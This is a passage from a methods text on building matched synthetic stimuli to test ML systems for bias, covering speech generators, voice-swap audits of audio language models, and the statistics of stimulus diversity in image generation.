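Age raises the same problem. Wrinkles are surely part of looking sixty and shirt colour isn't, but grey hair could be counted either way. Some combinations of age and other attributes hardly exist, such as a bearded six-year-old, so the average over $n$ can cover only faces that make sense at both ages. Balakrishnan and colleagues removed children and teenagers from their main analysis, partly because gender affected the error rates differently at those ages.

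One solution is to test a narrower visible feature, such as hair length, which an editor can change without altering the face. Skin tone also works if it means the colour of the skin and not perceived ethnicity, which depends on many features. Results about these features are easier to defend, and an engineer can act on them, for example by collecting more photographs of short-haired women. But they don't replace the original question, because people who ask whether a system is fair to women usually aren't asking about hair length.

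A change in earrings counts as drift if earrings are on the list of things that must stay fixed. Balakrishnan and colleagues remark that whether earrings belong to the definition of gender depends on the culture, and where they do, a generator that changes them along with gender is making the requested change.

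## Isolating one property in speech

Matched pairs are harder to make in speech than in images. After editing a photograph of a cow, an experimenter can copy the cow's original pixels back, but no stretch of a recording contains only the accent or only the emotion, because each moment of speech carries all the properties in this table.

| Component | What it is in the sound | How an experimenter can set it |
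|---|---|---|
| Words | The sequence of phonemes | Type the text |
| Speaker | The resonances of one person's throat and mouth, plus that person's usual pitch and habits | Choose a stock voice or clone a sample |
| Accent | Regular differences in vowels, consonants, rhythm and melody | Choose a voice that has it, or ask for it in words |
| Emotion | Joint changes in pitch, pace, loudness and voice quality | Use a tag, an instruction or an emotional sample |
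| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz | Use a tag, or process the clip afterwards |
| Timing | Pace, pauses and the length of each sound | Use a speed tag, or cut and stretch the clip afterwards |
| Loudness | The size of the sound wave | Multiply the finished wave by a constant |
| Recording channel | Microphone, room echo, noise, compression | Apply the same filter to every clip |

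### What current generators can set separately

Some TTS systems now have a separate control for most of these rows. The one in *A Unified Neural Codec Language Model for Selective Editable Text to Speech* (2026) accepts tags for five emotions and for five levels each of pitch, energy and speed, and takes the speaker's voice from a sample. But changing one setting may still affect other properties, because a generator learns from recordings in which those properties are correlated. In *Controllable Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Masked-Autoencoded Style-Rich Representation* (2025), small networks given only a clip's labels for age, gender and emotional tone predicted its pitch labels exactly about 40% of the time, and to within one step more than 80% of the time. The paper warns that conflicting settings, such as an unusual pitch for the requested age, can reduce both sound quality and control,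 and suggests drawing the pitch from whatever is usual for the other labels. That may well improve the speech, but an experimenter who wants to vary gender at constant pitch needs the unusual combinations.

Pitch is fairly easy to change on its own. In *Unlocking Fine-Grained and Within-Utterance Speaking Style Control in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026), changing only the pitch part of a style prompt from high to low worked in 96.3% of cases and lowered the voice by 36.1 Hz on average. Speaker similarity was 0.76, where 1 means identical speaker embeddings, so the voice may have changed a little too. Emotion is harder to separate from the speaker. In *Location Matters* (2026), Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens varied which layers of a TTS network receive the voice prompt and which receive the style prompt. Both prompts worked best in early layers, so a designer has to balance fidelity to the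 voice against expressiveness.

Many newer systems accept a plain description of the voice. In *Beyond Controllability*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) used classifiers to check how well clips from seven of these systems matched the descriptions. Six of the seven produced the requested gender more than 88% of the time for both men and women. When asked for an elderly voice, four systems produced one less often than the chance rate of 25%. North American English was the only accent that all seven produced reliably. At least four systems fell below chance on each of the South Asian, South African and Oceanian accents, and the outputs also leaned towards neutral emotion. Some of these failures may be classifier errors, but an experimenter who asks for a South African voice still can't assume that the clip contains one.

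Cloning a voice from a sample avoids the need to describe an accent, but it copies the accent along with the voice, as Yang and Hansen (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*. This is most obvious when a cloned speaker switches languages. In *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used cloned voices of French speakers to generate English speech. Their method reduced the French that a language detector found in the clips by 73%, while speaker similarity fell by 0.042. Cho and Lee (2026) report in *Accent Analogy Guidance* that the usual ways of adjusting a generator stay close to a single trade-off curve, on which a more native accent comes with less similarity to the speaker. Their method does better than this curve on four open models. Part of the measured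 loss of similarity may be unavoidable, because a speaker embedding can encode accent, and a clone without the accent would then score lower even if it kept everything else about the voice.

Given these limits, experimenters mostly use designs that need only the controls that work. They can keep the voice and change the words, keep the words and change the voice, or keep both and process the finished audio.

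### Same voice, different words

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, such as "bail" and "fail". In *Training Articulatory Inversion Models for Interspeaker Consistency*, McGhee, Gales and Knill (2025) generated sets of such words to test networks that estimate a speaker's tongue and lip movements from sound alone.

To find the sets, they treated each word in a pronunciation dictionary as a point in a graph and linked two words if swapping one phoneme turns one into the other. They then looked for cliques, which are groups in which every word is linked to every other. Requiring a clique ensures that all the words vary in the same position. It excludes chains such as "bail", "fail", "fall", where the first two words differ in their first consonant and the last two in their vowel, because "bail" and "fall" differ by two sounds and so aren't linked.

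A standard algorithm lists the cliques, and the team chose ten sets each for American English, British English and Russian. Half of the sets vary a vowel and the other half a consonant. The team synthesised the words with Google's Standard voices because these vary little in melody and timing on single words but still sound like distinct speakers. A more expressive generator might pronounce "bail" with a falling melody and "fail" with a rising one, which would add a nuisance property to every pair.

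The program aligns the tested network's outputs for the words in a set and takes the tongue and lip positions at the point where the outputs differ most. A simple classifier then predicts from these positions which sound the speaker made. Its accuracy was 92% on real measurements from 18 people. On outputs from the best network, which was trained on many speakers, its accuracy was 98.6% for English and 94.4% for Russian, compared with 93.7% and 86.7% for an earlier network trained on a single speaker.

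A network could also reach high accuracy here by merely passing on differences in sound. "Bail", "pale" and "mail" all begin with the lips closing in the same way, and differ in whether the vocal folds vibrate or air escapes through the nose. A network that has learned about tongues and lips should place these three close together and "fail" further away, while one that relies on sound would separate them all. McGhee and colleagues added such words to one of the sets and counted how often a network got the order of distances right. The network with the best classification score was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 100% for a slightly less accurate variant and about 50% for random combinations of audio features. The top network's errors on words that should get the same response mean that it probably owed some of its accuracy to the sound itself.

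Swapping one phoneme also changes the sounds around it. The tongue starts moving towards the vowel during the consonant, and a vowel after "p" usually starts at a higher pitch than one after "b". These changes are part of the target property because human speakers make them too, but they mean that a phoneme swap can't show which acoustic detail a network responds to.

### Same words, different voice

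Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceBBQ*, built a far larger set to test whether audio language models' answers depend on who is speaking. They started from BBQ, a written test of social bias. Each item describes people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Items have an ambiguous version, where the text doesn't support any answer and "unknown" is correct, and an unambiguous version, where the text gives the answer.

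The team used 16 stock voices from the Kokoro-TTS generator to read each of the 58,492 descriptions aloud, producing 935,872 clips. The voices covered two genders and two accents, American and British, with four voices for each combination. The questions and answer options remained as text. Using four voices per combination reduces the influence of any one speaker, although stock voices can still act as a kind of template.

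As a manipulation check, the team ran gender and accent classifiers on the clips. Their outputs matched the intended labels for 96.5% and 94.8% of clips, respectively. The gender classifier's output matched the label for all the female clips but only 93.16% of the male ones, and the accent classifier's matched for 99.49% of the British clips but only 90.15% of the American ones. About 46,000 American clips failed the check. Each voice reads 58,492 descriptions, so one odd American voice could account for every failure, in which case the fix would be to replace it. If the failures are spread evenly across voices, they may just be the classifier's ordinary errors.

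Choi and colleagues tested two audio language models, LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. To examine the effect of content, they averaged over all 16 voices and compared each model's bias scores in 11 social categories with those of the text model it was built on. Qwen2-Audio's scores correlated strongly with its text model's ($r = 0.84$ for ambiguous items and 0.85 for unambiguous ones), and LLaMA-Omni's correlated less strongly ($r = 0.62$ and 0.30). They conclude that Qwen2-Audio largely inherited its biases from its text model.

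The published figures make this doubtful. On unambiguous items about race and class, the text model behind Qwen2-Audio answered 99.3% correctly and still received a bias score of −0.363, where 0 means no bias. A model that is nearly always right can rarely favour anyone, so most of that score must come from the items or the scoring formula. Qwen2-Audio was also mostly right, so it would get a similar score on the same items even if it had inherited nothing from the text model. LLaMA-Omni answered only 53% to 66% correctly, depending on the category, which could explain its weaker correlation. The scores for ambiguous items don't help, since in the tables they equal the unambiguous scores multiplied by the share of wrong answers.

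Comparing voices avoids this problem because the items are the same for each voice. Changing the speaker's gender significantly altered LLaMA-Omni's answers about gender identity, socioeconomic status and race, and changing the accent did so for the first two categories. The shifts were small. The bias score differed between male and female voices by 0.04 for gender identity and 0.05 for socioeconomic status. The largest reported shift, 0.073 for items that combine race and class, is best ignored because the accuracy figures for those items are inconsistent. LLaMA-Omni's accuracy is given as 63.2% with female voices and 37.6% with male ones, which averages 50.4%, but the overall figure for the same clips is 62.2%. Qwen2-Audio showed no significant effect of gender or accent in any category.

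Choi and colleagues had expected the opposite, because Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder was trained together with its language model and could pass on more of the voice. They now attribute the result to that same design difference. But the two models also differ in their training data and underlying text models, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

### Same words and voice, one acoustic change

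Processing a finished clip gives the tightest control. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used this method to audit six speech judges, which are audio language models that rate the quality or naturalness of speech. Developers use such ratings to select training data and to reward other models, so a judge that rewards the wrong property can pass the fault on to the models trained with its ratings.

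For loudness, the team synthesised 80 sentences, 20 with each of four TTS systems, and set them all to the same quiet level. They then multiplied each wave by $10^{g/20}$ to change its level by $g$ decibels. A change of +6 dB doubles the amplitude and leaves everything else the same, so the pairs are strictly matched. The five judges that can compare two clips received each pair in both orders. This turned out to be necessary, because in another test one judge chose the second clip in 91.6% of the comparisons it decided.

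The table gives the average share of comparisons that the altered clip won, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 means no preference.

| Altered clip, against its reference | Five judges (range) | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB louder | 0.578 (0.541–0.616) | 0.612 |
| Fuller sentence, same meaning | 0.707 (0.570–0.846) | 0.547 |
| Sad delivery instead of neutral | 0.403 (0.328–0.555) | 0.217 |
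| Happy delivery instead of neutral | 0.531 (0.470–0.598) | 0.407 |

With ties counted as one half, a score of 0.578 means that the louder clip won about 16 percentage points more often than it lost. The effect is modest, and people showed it too. Even the loudest clips were slightly quieter than the emotional recordings as the team played them, so the judges may favour a normal level over a quiet one. Tests at higher levels would show whether they keep favouring louder clips.

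Adding silence had the largest effect in the audit, but only for one judge, UniSRM. When the team added a second of silence at each end of a clip, the padded clip scored 0.069 with UniSRM and between 0.42 and 0.51 with three other judges. UniSRM gave the padded and unpadded clips almost identical marks when it rated them one at a time, so an experimenter who recorded only those marks would have missed the effect.

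The fuller sentences contain more information but also last longer, so Huo and colleagues made two further versions of each short sentence, one padded with silence to match the longer clip and one with the sentence repeated. Neither beat the original, with averages of 0.41 and 0.46, while the fuller sentence still scored 0.70 against the padded one. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the preference.

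The emotional clips are human recordings, not generated ones. Ten speakers each read the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. Both clips in a pair have the same words and speaker, but a sad reading can be slower and flatter, with longer pauses, and any of these differences could have lowered its score. Asking the judges for reasons would not have helped much to identify which one did. The words "loud" and "volume" never appeared in the UniSRM explanations that the team searched, although loudness had changed UniSRM's choices.

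### Clinical cases in cloned voices

Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, used the second design to test whether an audio language model's advice on surgery depends on how the patient sounds. They generated readings of 170 clinical cases, each in 36 cloned voice profiles. Twelve profiles came from volunteers in a public speech collection, balanced between men and women and between people in their twenties and people aged 60 or over. The other 24 came from four speakers who had each recorded six styles, such as happy, sad and whispered.

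The team chose the volunteers by listening to their voices, because in 23% of the 200 profiles they checked, the voice did not match the speaker's stated age or gender. The generator made three versions of every sentence, and the team kept the one with the lowest word error rate (WER), as measured by a speech recogniser. The finished clips had an average WER of 6.4%.

The biggest differences were between text and audio. When six models answered directly, GPT-4o-mini recommended surgery in 26.5% of the written cases but 5.3% of the spoken ones, while DeSTA2.5 went from 53.9% to 88.8%. Tam and Chen attribute GPT-4o-mini's drop to cues in the voice, but this comparison can't show that, because moving from text to audio changes the whole form of the input, not just who is speaking. The results also changed with automatic transcripts of the clips, even though the transcripts contain no voice.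 Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of the original texts, 75.3% of the clips and 14.8% of the transcripts.

Comparisons between voices are more informative. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the widest age gap, recommending surgery for 85.3% of the cases read in young voices and 73.5% of those in old voices. DeSTA2.5 had the widest gender gap, with 93.5% for male voices and 83.7% for female voices according to the table (the text gives 92.5% and 84.5%). When the models first had to name the likely disease, no gender difference remained significant, but five of the six models still showed a significant age difference. The average age gap fell only slightly, from 4.0 points to 3.7 by the table's figures, and in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B it reversed, with surgery recommended more often for old voices.

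Emotion made little difference to most of the models. But when asked to name the emotion, five of the six were right at most 17% of the time, so they may not have detected it. DeSTA2.5 was right 40.5% of the time, and it recommended surgery in 92.5% of cases read sadly and 84.7% of those read happily.

The old voices averaged 42.4 seconds per case and had a word error rate of 8.9%, compared with 34.0 seconds and 6.1% for the young voices. The age gap in a model's advice might therefore come from the patient's apparent age, from errors in recognizing symptoms, or from an association between slow speech and illness. Running the text part of the model on separate transcripts of the old and young clips would test whether recognition errors explain the gap. If the gap appears there too, those errors are enough to produce it.

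### Separating pitch from the rest of a voice

Every voice swap has the same difficulty, because it changes several acoustic properties at once. Compared with a male voice, a female voice usually has a higher pitch and, because the throat and mouth are smaller, higher resonances. It often differs in breathiness and melody too. Accents also differ in several properties. Replacing a male voice with a female one can therefore show that a network responds to the speaker's category, or to something that goes with it, but not which acoustic property caused the response.

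Choi and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni's answers changed with the speaker's gender. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, asked it directly whether a speaker was male or female, and it was right only 36% of the time. They also found no significant gender stereotyping in its answers. These results don't contradict each other, because a network can respond to a property that it can't name. But the male and female Kokoro voices may also differ in clarity or pace, and LLaMA-Omni's answers may have changed because of those differences instead.

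Separating pitch from the rest requires voices that seldom occur naturally. Let $f(p, r)$ be the tested network's response to a voice with pitch $p$ and remaining properties $r$, and let M and F stand for typical male and female values. A voice swap measures $f(p_F, r_F) - f(p_M, r_M)$, which splits into

$$\bigl[f(p_F, r_M) - f(p_M, r_M)\bigr] + \bigl[f(p_F, r_F) - f(p_F, r_M)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of pitch, and the second is the effect of everything else. Both contain $f(p_F, r_M)$, a man's voice raised to a woman's pitch with its resonances left in place. Playing a recording faster won't produce this, because it raises the resonances too. The experimenter needs software that analyses the two separately and rebuilds the sound. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the response is the probability that a network calls the speaker a lawyer and not a legal assistant:

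| | Pitch 120 Hz | Pitch 210 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of a man's voice | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Rest of a woman's voice | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The ordinary voice swap gives a difference of 0.20. Pitch accounts for 0.05 of it in both rows, and the other properties account for 0.15. If the effect of pitch differed between the rows, it would depend on the rest of the voice, and there would be no single way to divide the total.

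Rebuilding the sound after a pitch shift leaves artifacts, and only the two unnatural voices were shifted. If the artifacts add the same amount $a$ to the response for both, the apparent change from 120 to 210 Hz is $-0.05 + a$ in the man's row and $-0.05 - a$ in the woman's, so the average is still right. The average is wrong if raising a voice distorts it more than lowering it does. A useful extra control is to shift the pitch of some clips and then shift it back, which leaves the artifacts but restores the original pitch.

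Holtermann and colleagues matched 1,370 real and synthetic clips so that each sentence had a male and a female version with similar accent, age and length. Eight audio language models then chose between pairs of terms such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the strongest stereotyping for professions, with a log odds ratio of 0.63, meaning that the odds of its choosing the typically male profession were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the team altered the recordings' pitch, the stereotyped choices shifted with it. Pitch is therefore at least part of the cause in these models, though other features of the voice may matter too.

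Speech translation systems sometimes have to choose a masculine or feminine word for the speaker. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) measured which parts of the sound influenced that choice. The most influential frequencies were from 350 to 2,500 Hz, where the main resonances lie, rather than those of the pitch itself. Pitch may therefore matter less than people had assumed, and the paper concludes that changing it alone wouldn't be enough to hide a speaker's gender. However, a voice at 120 Hz also contains energy at 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on, and the spacing of these harmonics reveals the pitch even in the upper range, which is why people can hear pitch over a telephone that cuts off the lowest frequencies. Only clips that shift pitch and resonances independently would show which of them the systems use.

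Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, applied the same logic to voice quality. They used voice conversion, which alters an existing recording, to make each speaker breathy, creaky, or creaky only towards the end. Crossing these versions with male and female voices gave 4,784 spoken prompts, which several speech models then continued. Voice quality had no reliable effect on the content of the continuations. Gender did, but only in VAE-GSLM, the one model that could reproduce distinct speakers. Two of the others continued every prompt in the same fixed voice, so their lack of an effect is weak evidence about bias. Even "breathy" combines several acoustic properties here, since the conversion set four measures at once.

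### Accents and voices that cloning changes

If cloning weakens an accent, an experiment that uses cloned voices to study accent will underestimate the accent's effect. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with a heavy regional accent. Sixty-seven native listeners, none from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers, compared the clones with the originals. For two of the systems, they rated the accented clones as less similar to their originals than the standard clones were to theirs. For the third, ElevenLabs, ratings were lower for both groups of speakers, and accent made no reliable difference.

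Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speakers. Both results fit with the systems pushing accents towards the standard, although nobody rated accent strength directly. The two groups of speakers came from different collections, one of them conversational, so accent is confounded with speaking style and recording conditions. If cloning turned casual speech into careful reading, the clones would be clearer and less like the originals even if the accent stayed the same.

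An automatic check could easily miss the change. On one common speaker-embedding model, the distance between original and clone was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard ones. But recordings of the same speaker also varied more in the accented group. Subtracting that variation left distances of 0.074 and 0.079, which suggests no difference between the groups, although the listeners heard one.

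Losses also vary between generators. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested six cloning systems on speakers who identify as not cisgender and on a comparison group that they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Sixteen listeners rated each clone's similarity to its original from 0 to 100. The first group's clones scored lower with LinaSpeech (39.9 compared with 58.9) and XTTS (42.9 compared with 55.0), but about 7 points higher with three other systems. The sixth, Zonos, showed no reliable difference. The listening test used only four speakers from each group, and again the groups came from different collections, so the results are better evidence about these generators on these voices than about the two populations.

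The automatic measures did not match the listeners' judgments or each other. For Zonos, one embedding model placed the first group's clones closer to their originals, another placed them further away, and a third showed no difference. A program that predicts how people rate sound quality gave the first group lower scores on all six systems. Francis and colleagues suspect that these tools were trained on too few such voices. If so, the tools are least reliable as manipulation checks for the speakers an experiment on bias most needs to represent well, so listeners who know the accent or community should judge at least some of the clips.

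## Stimulus diversity and its trade-off with control

*Stimulus diversity* is how widely a set covers the population that the conclusion is about, so the number of files alone is not enough to judge it. VoiceBBQ contains almost a million clips but only 16 voices, eight British and eight American. This is plenty for a conclusion about how LLaMA-Omni responds to these particular voices, but not necessarily for one about British and American speakers in general, because the model might answer another speaker differently.

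The effect $\Delta$ is an average over the nuisance properties, so it has no definite value until the experimenter decides which scenes, speakers and styles the population includes and how often each occurs. Images of one road crossing in every kind of weather may be diverse enough to test the camera at that crossing, but they are a poor basis for a conclusion about road crossings in general.

### Treating stimuli as a sample

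Psycholinguists ran into this problem with words. Suppose people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. The usual significance test allowed for differences between people but not for differences between words. It treated the words as *fixed*, as if they were the only nouns and verbs of interest, although the conclusion was about nouns and verbs in general. Herbert Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, argued that the words are a sample just as the people are, and that another sample might have given another result. He proposed combining a test over people, $F_1$, with a test over words, $F_2$. (An F statistic compares the size of an effect with the variation expected by chance.) The combination is

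$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either. An effect with $F_1 = 12$ and $F_2 = 4$ gets only 3.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often each test reports an effect that doesn't exist. In extreme cases, the separate tests did so at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's statistic was too cautious when the words differed little from one another. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, writing about social psychology almost forty years after Clark, still called the fallacy "pervasive but largely ignored" in their paper's title. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, from Psychological Statistics, introduced that paper to readers. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) later showed, in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*,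 that with a fixed number of stimuli, adding participants improves the chance of detecting a real effect only up to a ceiling, which can be far below 100%.

An experiment on one tested network has a single participant, so the stimuli are the only sample. But images of the same scene can play the part that extra participants play in psychology, as something cheap to add that soon stops helping. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much a sand background lowers a network's confidence in "cow". The experimenter writes prompts for $S$ scenes and makes $m$ matched pairs of each scene, using a new seed for each pair. The effect of sand varies between scenes with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and within a scene with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The standard error of the average effect is then

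$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S m}}.$$

Suppose the between-scene standard deviation is $\sigma_b = 0.10$ and the within-scene standard deviation is $\sigma_w = 0.30$ (invented values). With 20 scenes and 50 seeds per scene, or 1,000 pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.01/20 + 0.09/1000} \approx 0.024$. If each pair came from a different scene, its variance would be $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$, and about 170 pairs would give the same precision.

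| Scenes | Seeds per scene | Pairs | Standard error | Worth this many independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.024 | 170 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.023 | 196 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 714 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 1,000 |

Ten times as many seeds barely help, while ten times as many scenes halve the standard error without adding a single image.

Treating the 1,000 pairs in the first row as independent gives a standard error of about 0.010. If sand has no effect on average, this mistake produces a significant result in about 42% of experiments instead of 5%. Averaging the pairs within each scene and calculating the standard error from the 20 averages avoids the mistake.

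A matched set still needs many scenes. Matching cancels differences in how hard the scenes are, since a cow in fog is hard to see on any background. But the effect of a sand background may be larger in fog, and $\sigma_b$ measures how much the effect varies across scenes.

New scenes usually take more work than new seeds. If preparing a scene takes as much work as making $k$ pairs, using roughly $m = \sqrt{k}\,\sigma_w/\sigma_b$ pairs per scene gives the most precise result for a given amount of work. With the invented values, that is 12 pairs per scene for $k = 16$ and 3 for $k = 1$.

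None of these formulas accounts for kinds of scenes that are missing from the set. Two hundred sunny pastures will give a small standard error for the effect of sand, but the estimate applies only to sunny days.

### How control narrows a set

In principle, a stimulus set can be both controlled and diverse if nuisance properties are the same within each matched pair but differ from one pair to the next. In practice, the two goals conflict because the methods that keep a pair matched work better on some pictures than on others.

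The simplest way to control a nuisance property is to hold it constant, but the result then applies only to that value. In Li's cut-outs, accuracy on airplanes fell only slightly against clouds but steeply against buildings. An experimenter who had used only clouds would have concluded that the background hardly matters for airplanes.

Discarding failed edits also makes a stimulus set less diverse, but the loss is harder to notice. Suppose an editor changes the background cleanly in 90% of simple scenes but only 30% of cluttered ones. If half of the original photographs are cluttered, only a quarter of the accepted pairs of original and edited photographs will be. If changing the background lowers the network's confidence by 0.02 in simple scenes and 0.10 in cluttered ones, the average drop is 0.06 for the original photographs but only 0.04 for the accepted pairs. Recording the acceptance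 rate for each kind of scene lets the experimenter weight the accepted pairs to match the original proportions. This works only if the accepted cluttered scenes are typical of cluttered scenes, which they may not be.

The generator can also reduce a set's diversity before anyone inspects it. In *Letting Trajectories Spread*, Wu, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe an "illusion of variety" in flow-matching generators, where changing the seed produces many images but few distinct kinds. They attribute it partly to the learned flow, which pulls different starting noise towards the same common outcomes. Strong guidance narrows the output further, and so does training on human preferences, which tends to reward what people expect. An experimenter who relies on seeds for diversity may therefore get precise results about only a narrow range of images.

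Wu and colleagues' remedy, OSCAR, generates several images together and pushes them apart. At each step, it estimates what each image will look like when finished and turns that estimate into a vector of features. It then finds the change that would most increase the volume the vectors span, as measured by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\bigl(I + ZZ^{\top}\bigr),$$

where each row of $Z$ is one image's features. For two vectors of length 1, the determinant is 3 if they are identical and 4 if they are at right angles. OSCAR also removes any part of the push that lies along the direction in which the generator is already moving the image. The aim is to spread the images sideways without disturbing their progress towards a clean picture. Wu and colleagues report more diverse sets at comparable image quality.

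OSCAR makes the images in a batch depend on one another, so they no longer count as independent draws. The push it applies to the images also depends on the prompt, so running it separately for each half of a matched pair could introduce unintended differences between the two. It would be safer to use OSCAR to generate varied starting images and then edit those to make the pairs.

### Truncation

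Older generators have a single setting that trades diversity for realism. A StyleGAN turns a vector $w$ into an image, and *truncation* moves this vector towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}).$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the vectors unchanged, while $\psi = 0.5$ halves each vector's distance from the average, which makes the images more typical of their class and more alike.

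Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this trade-off while searching for images that a classifier gets wrong. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each seed, the program generated an image of one class and gradually mixed its vector with that of a rival class until the classifier's label changed. The team collected 25 such images at each setting, and two people judged whether each was still a valid example of its original class. If it was, the classifier had mislabelled it.

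Each cell in the table gives the number of valid images out of 25, their diversity, and the number of valid faults per 100 seeds. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between valid images, so a higher value means the images look less alike.

| Truncation | Digits | Clothing | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\psi = 1$) | 11 / 0.194 / 2.2 | 23 / 0.240 / 5.3 | 13 / 0.424 / 4.7 |
| $\psi = 0.9$ | 12 / 0.224 / 2.3 | 24 / 0.236 / 4.8 | 13 / 0.404 / 5.2 |
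| $\psi = 0.8$ | 16 / 0.215 / 3.5 | 25 / 0.173 / 3.5 | 16 / 0.400 / 6.3 |
| $\psi = 0.7$ | 14 / 0.190 / 2.6 | 25 / 0.203 / 3.5 | 15 / 0.406 / 6.0 |
| $\psi = 0.6$ | 20 / 0.152 / 4.4 | 24 / 0.166 / 6.1 | 17 / 0.383 / 10.8 |
| $\psi = 0.5$ | 17 / 0.143 / 3.8 | 25 / 0.170 / 4.8 | 16 / 0.338 / 13.6 |
| Chosen per seed | 15 / 0.252 / 9.3 | 22 / 0.214 / 13.0 | 13 / 0.421 / 5.1 |

Truncation at $\psi = 0.5$ reduced diversity by 20% to 29% compared with no truncation. At $\psi = 0.6$, the number of valid digits rose from 11 to 20 out of 25, which is probably a real gain. Clothing images were almost always valid without truncation, so truncating them reduced diversity and improved validity very little. Merabishvili and colleagues recommend a value of about 0.6, but 25 images are too few to distinguish 20 valid digits from 17, so the best value is uncertain.

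The paper defines its fault rate as the share of valid images that the classifier gets wrong, but the published values equal the number of valid images divided by the number of seeds. They therefore measure how many faults the method finds per seed, not how many different faults it finds. At $\psi = 0.5$, colour photographs gave almost three times as many faults per seed as without truncation, but those images were also the most alike, so more of them may show the same weakness.

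Lowering $\psi$ for each seed only as far as necessary avoided much of the trade-off for digits. This gave the highest diversity of any setting and required 161 seeds, compared with 455 at $\psi = 0.6$. It had no clear benefit for colour photographs.

Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering the truncation parameter $\psi$ without mixing in another class, until the predicted label changed. For clothing, this produced 25 valid faults from 93 seeds. Truncation alone can therefore change a network's prediction, so both stimuli in a matched pair need the same $\psi$.

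### Default diversity and obedience to prompts

Another way to get variety from a text-to-image generator is to request it in the prompt. A generator that draws wooden tables whenever the prompt says "a table" may still draw a glass one on request. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) separately measured how much generators vary an attribute when the prompt doesn't mention it and how well they produce it when asked. They used a language model to list 494 attributes, such as materials and colours, for 30 everyday objects, and to write 930 prompts that mention no attribute and 14,641 that each request one.

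A vision-language model then estimated the probability $s(a)$ that each image showed attribute $a$. The score for an attribute is its average probability minus the average for its alternatives:

$$S(a) = \bar{s}(a) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{b \neq a}\bar{s}(b),$$

where $k$ is the number of attributes of that type. Suppose images of "a table" average 0.9 for wood, 0.2 for metal and 0.1 for glass. The scores are then 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. Default diversity is 1 minus the average size of the scores, ignoring their signs, which is 0.5 here. It would be 1 if all three materials were equally common. Obedience is the average score of the requested attribute when the prompt names it.

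| Generator (parameters) | Guidance scale | Default diversity | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Int (1.9 billion) | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int (1.9 billion) | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| Flow-Int (1.9 billion) | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (1.5 billion) | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion) | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

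Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger generators follow prompts more closely but produce less varied images by default. The evidence that size causes this is weak, since the four generators also differ in training data and design, and the largest isn't the one that follows prompts best. The comparison across guidance scales is cleaner because it uses one generator, Meta's internal Flow-Int. But some of the apparent diversity at low guidance could come from ambiguous images. If the vision-language model can't identify a table's material, it gives all the materials similar probabilities, and the formula scores that as perfect balance.

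Much of what a generator produces by default reflects its training data. For a version of Flow-Int trained on a single public collection, attribute scores in the generated images correlated at $r = 0.85$ with those in the training images. Some attributes were exceptions. Flying birds, for example, were fairly common in the training data but rarely appeared in the generated images unless the prompt specified them.

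For an experimenter, how reliably a generator follows prompts matters more than how diverse its default images are, because the prompts can specify the variation. They can request wooden, metal and glass tables in the same proportions as in the population. But this adds variety only in the properties specified, while others, such as the lamp, the wall and the camera angle, stay at their defaults. Generators also fail to follow some prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 often drew birds with closed wings unprompted but struggled to do so on request, and all four generators put pillows on a bed described as having none. A manipulation check should therefore cover the nuisance properties that the prompts request as well as the target property. Writing many prompts from one template also carries risks, which are covered under template bias.

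### Nine animals in one style

Doshi and colleagues' anagrams, made from rearranged patches, control arrangement almost perfectly but show only nine animals in one style of painting. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model limits which arrangements the set can include, and that more varied stimuli might reveal subtler effects.

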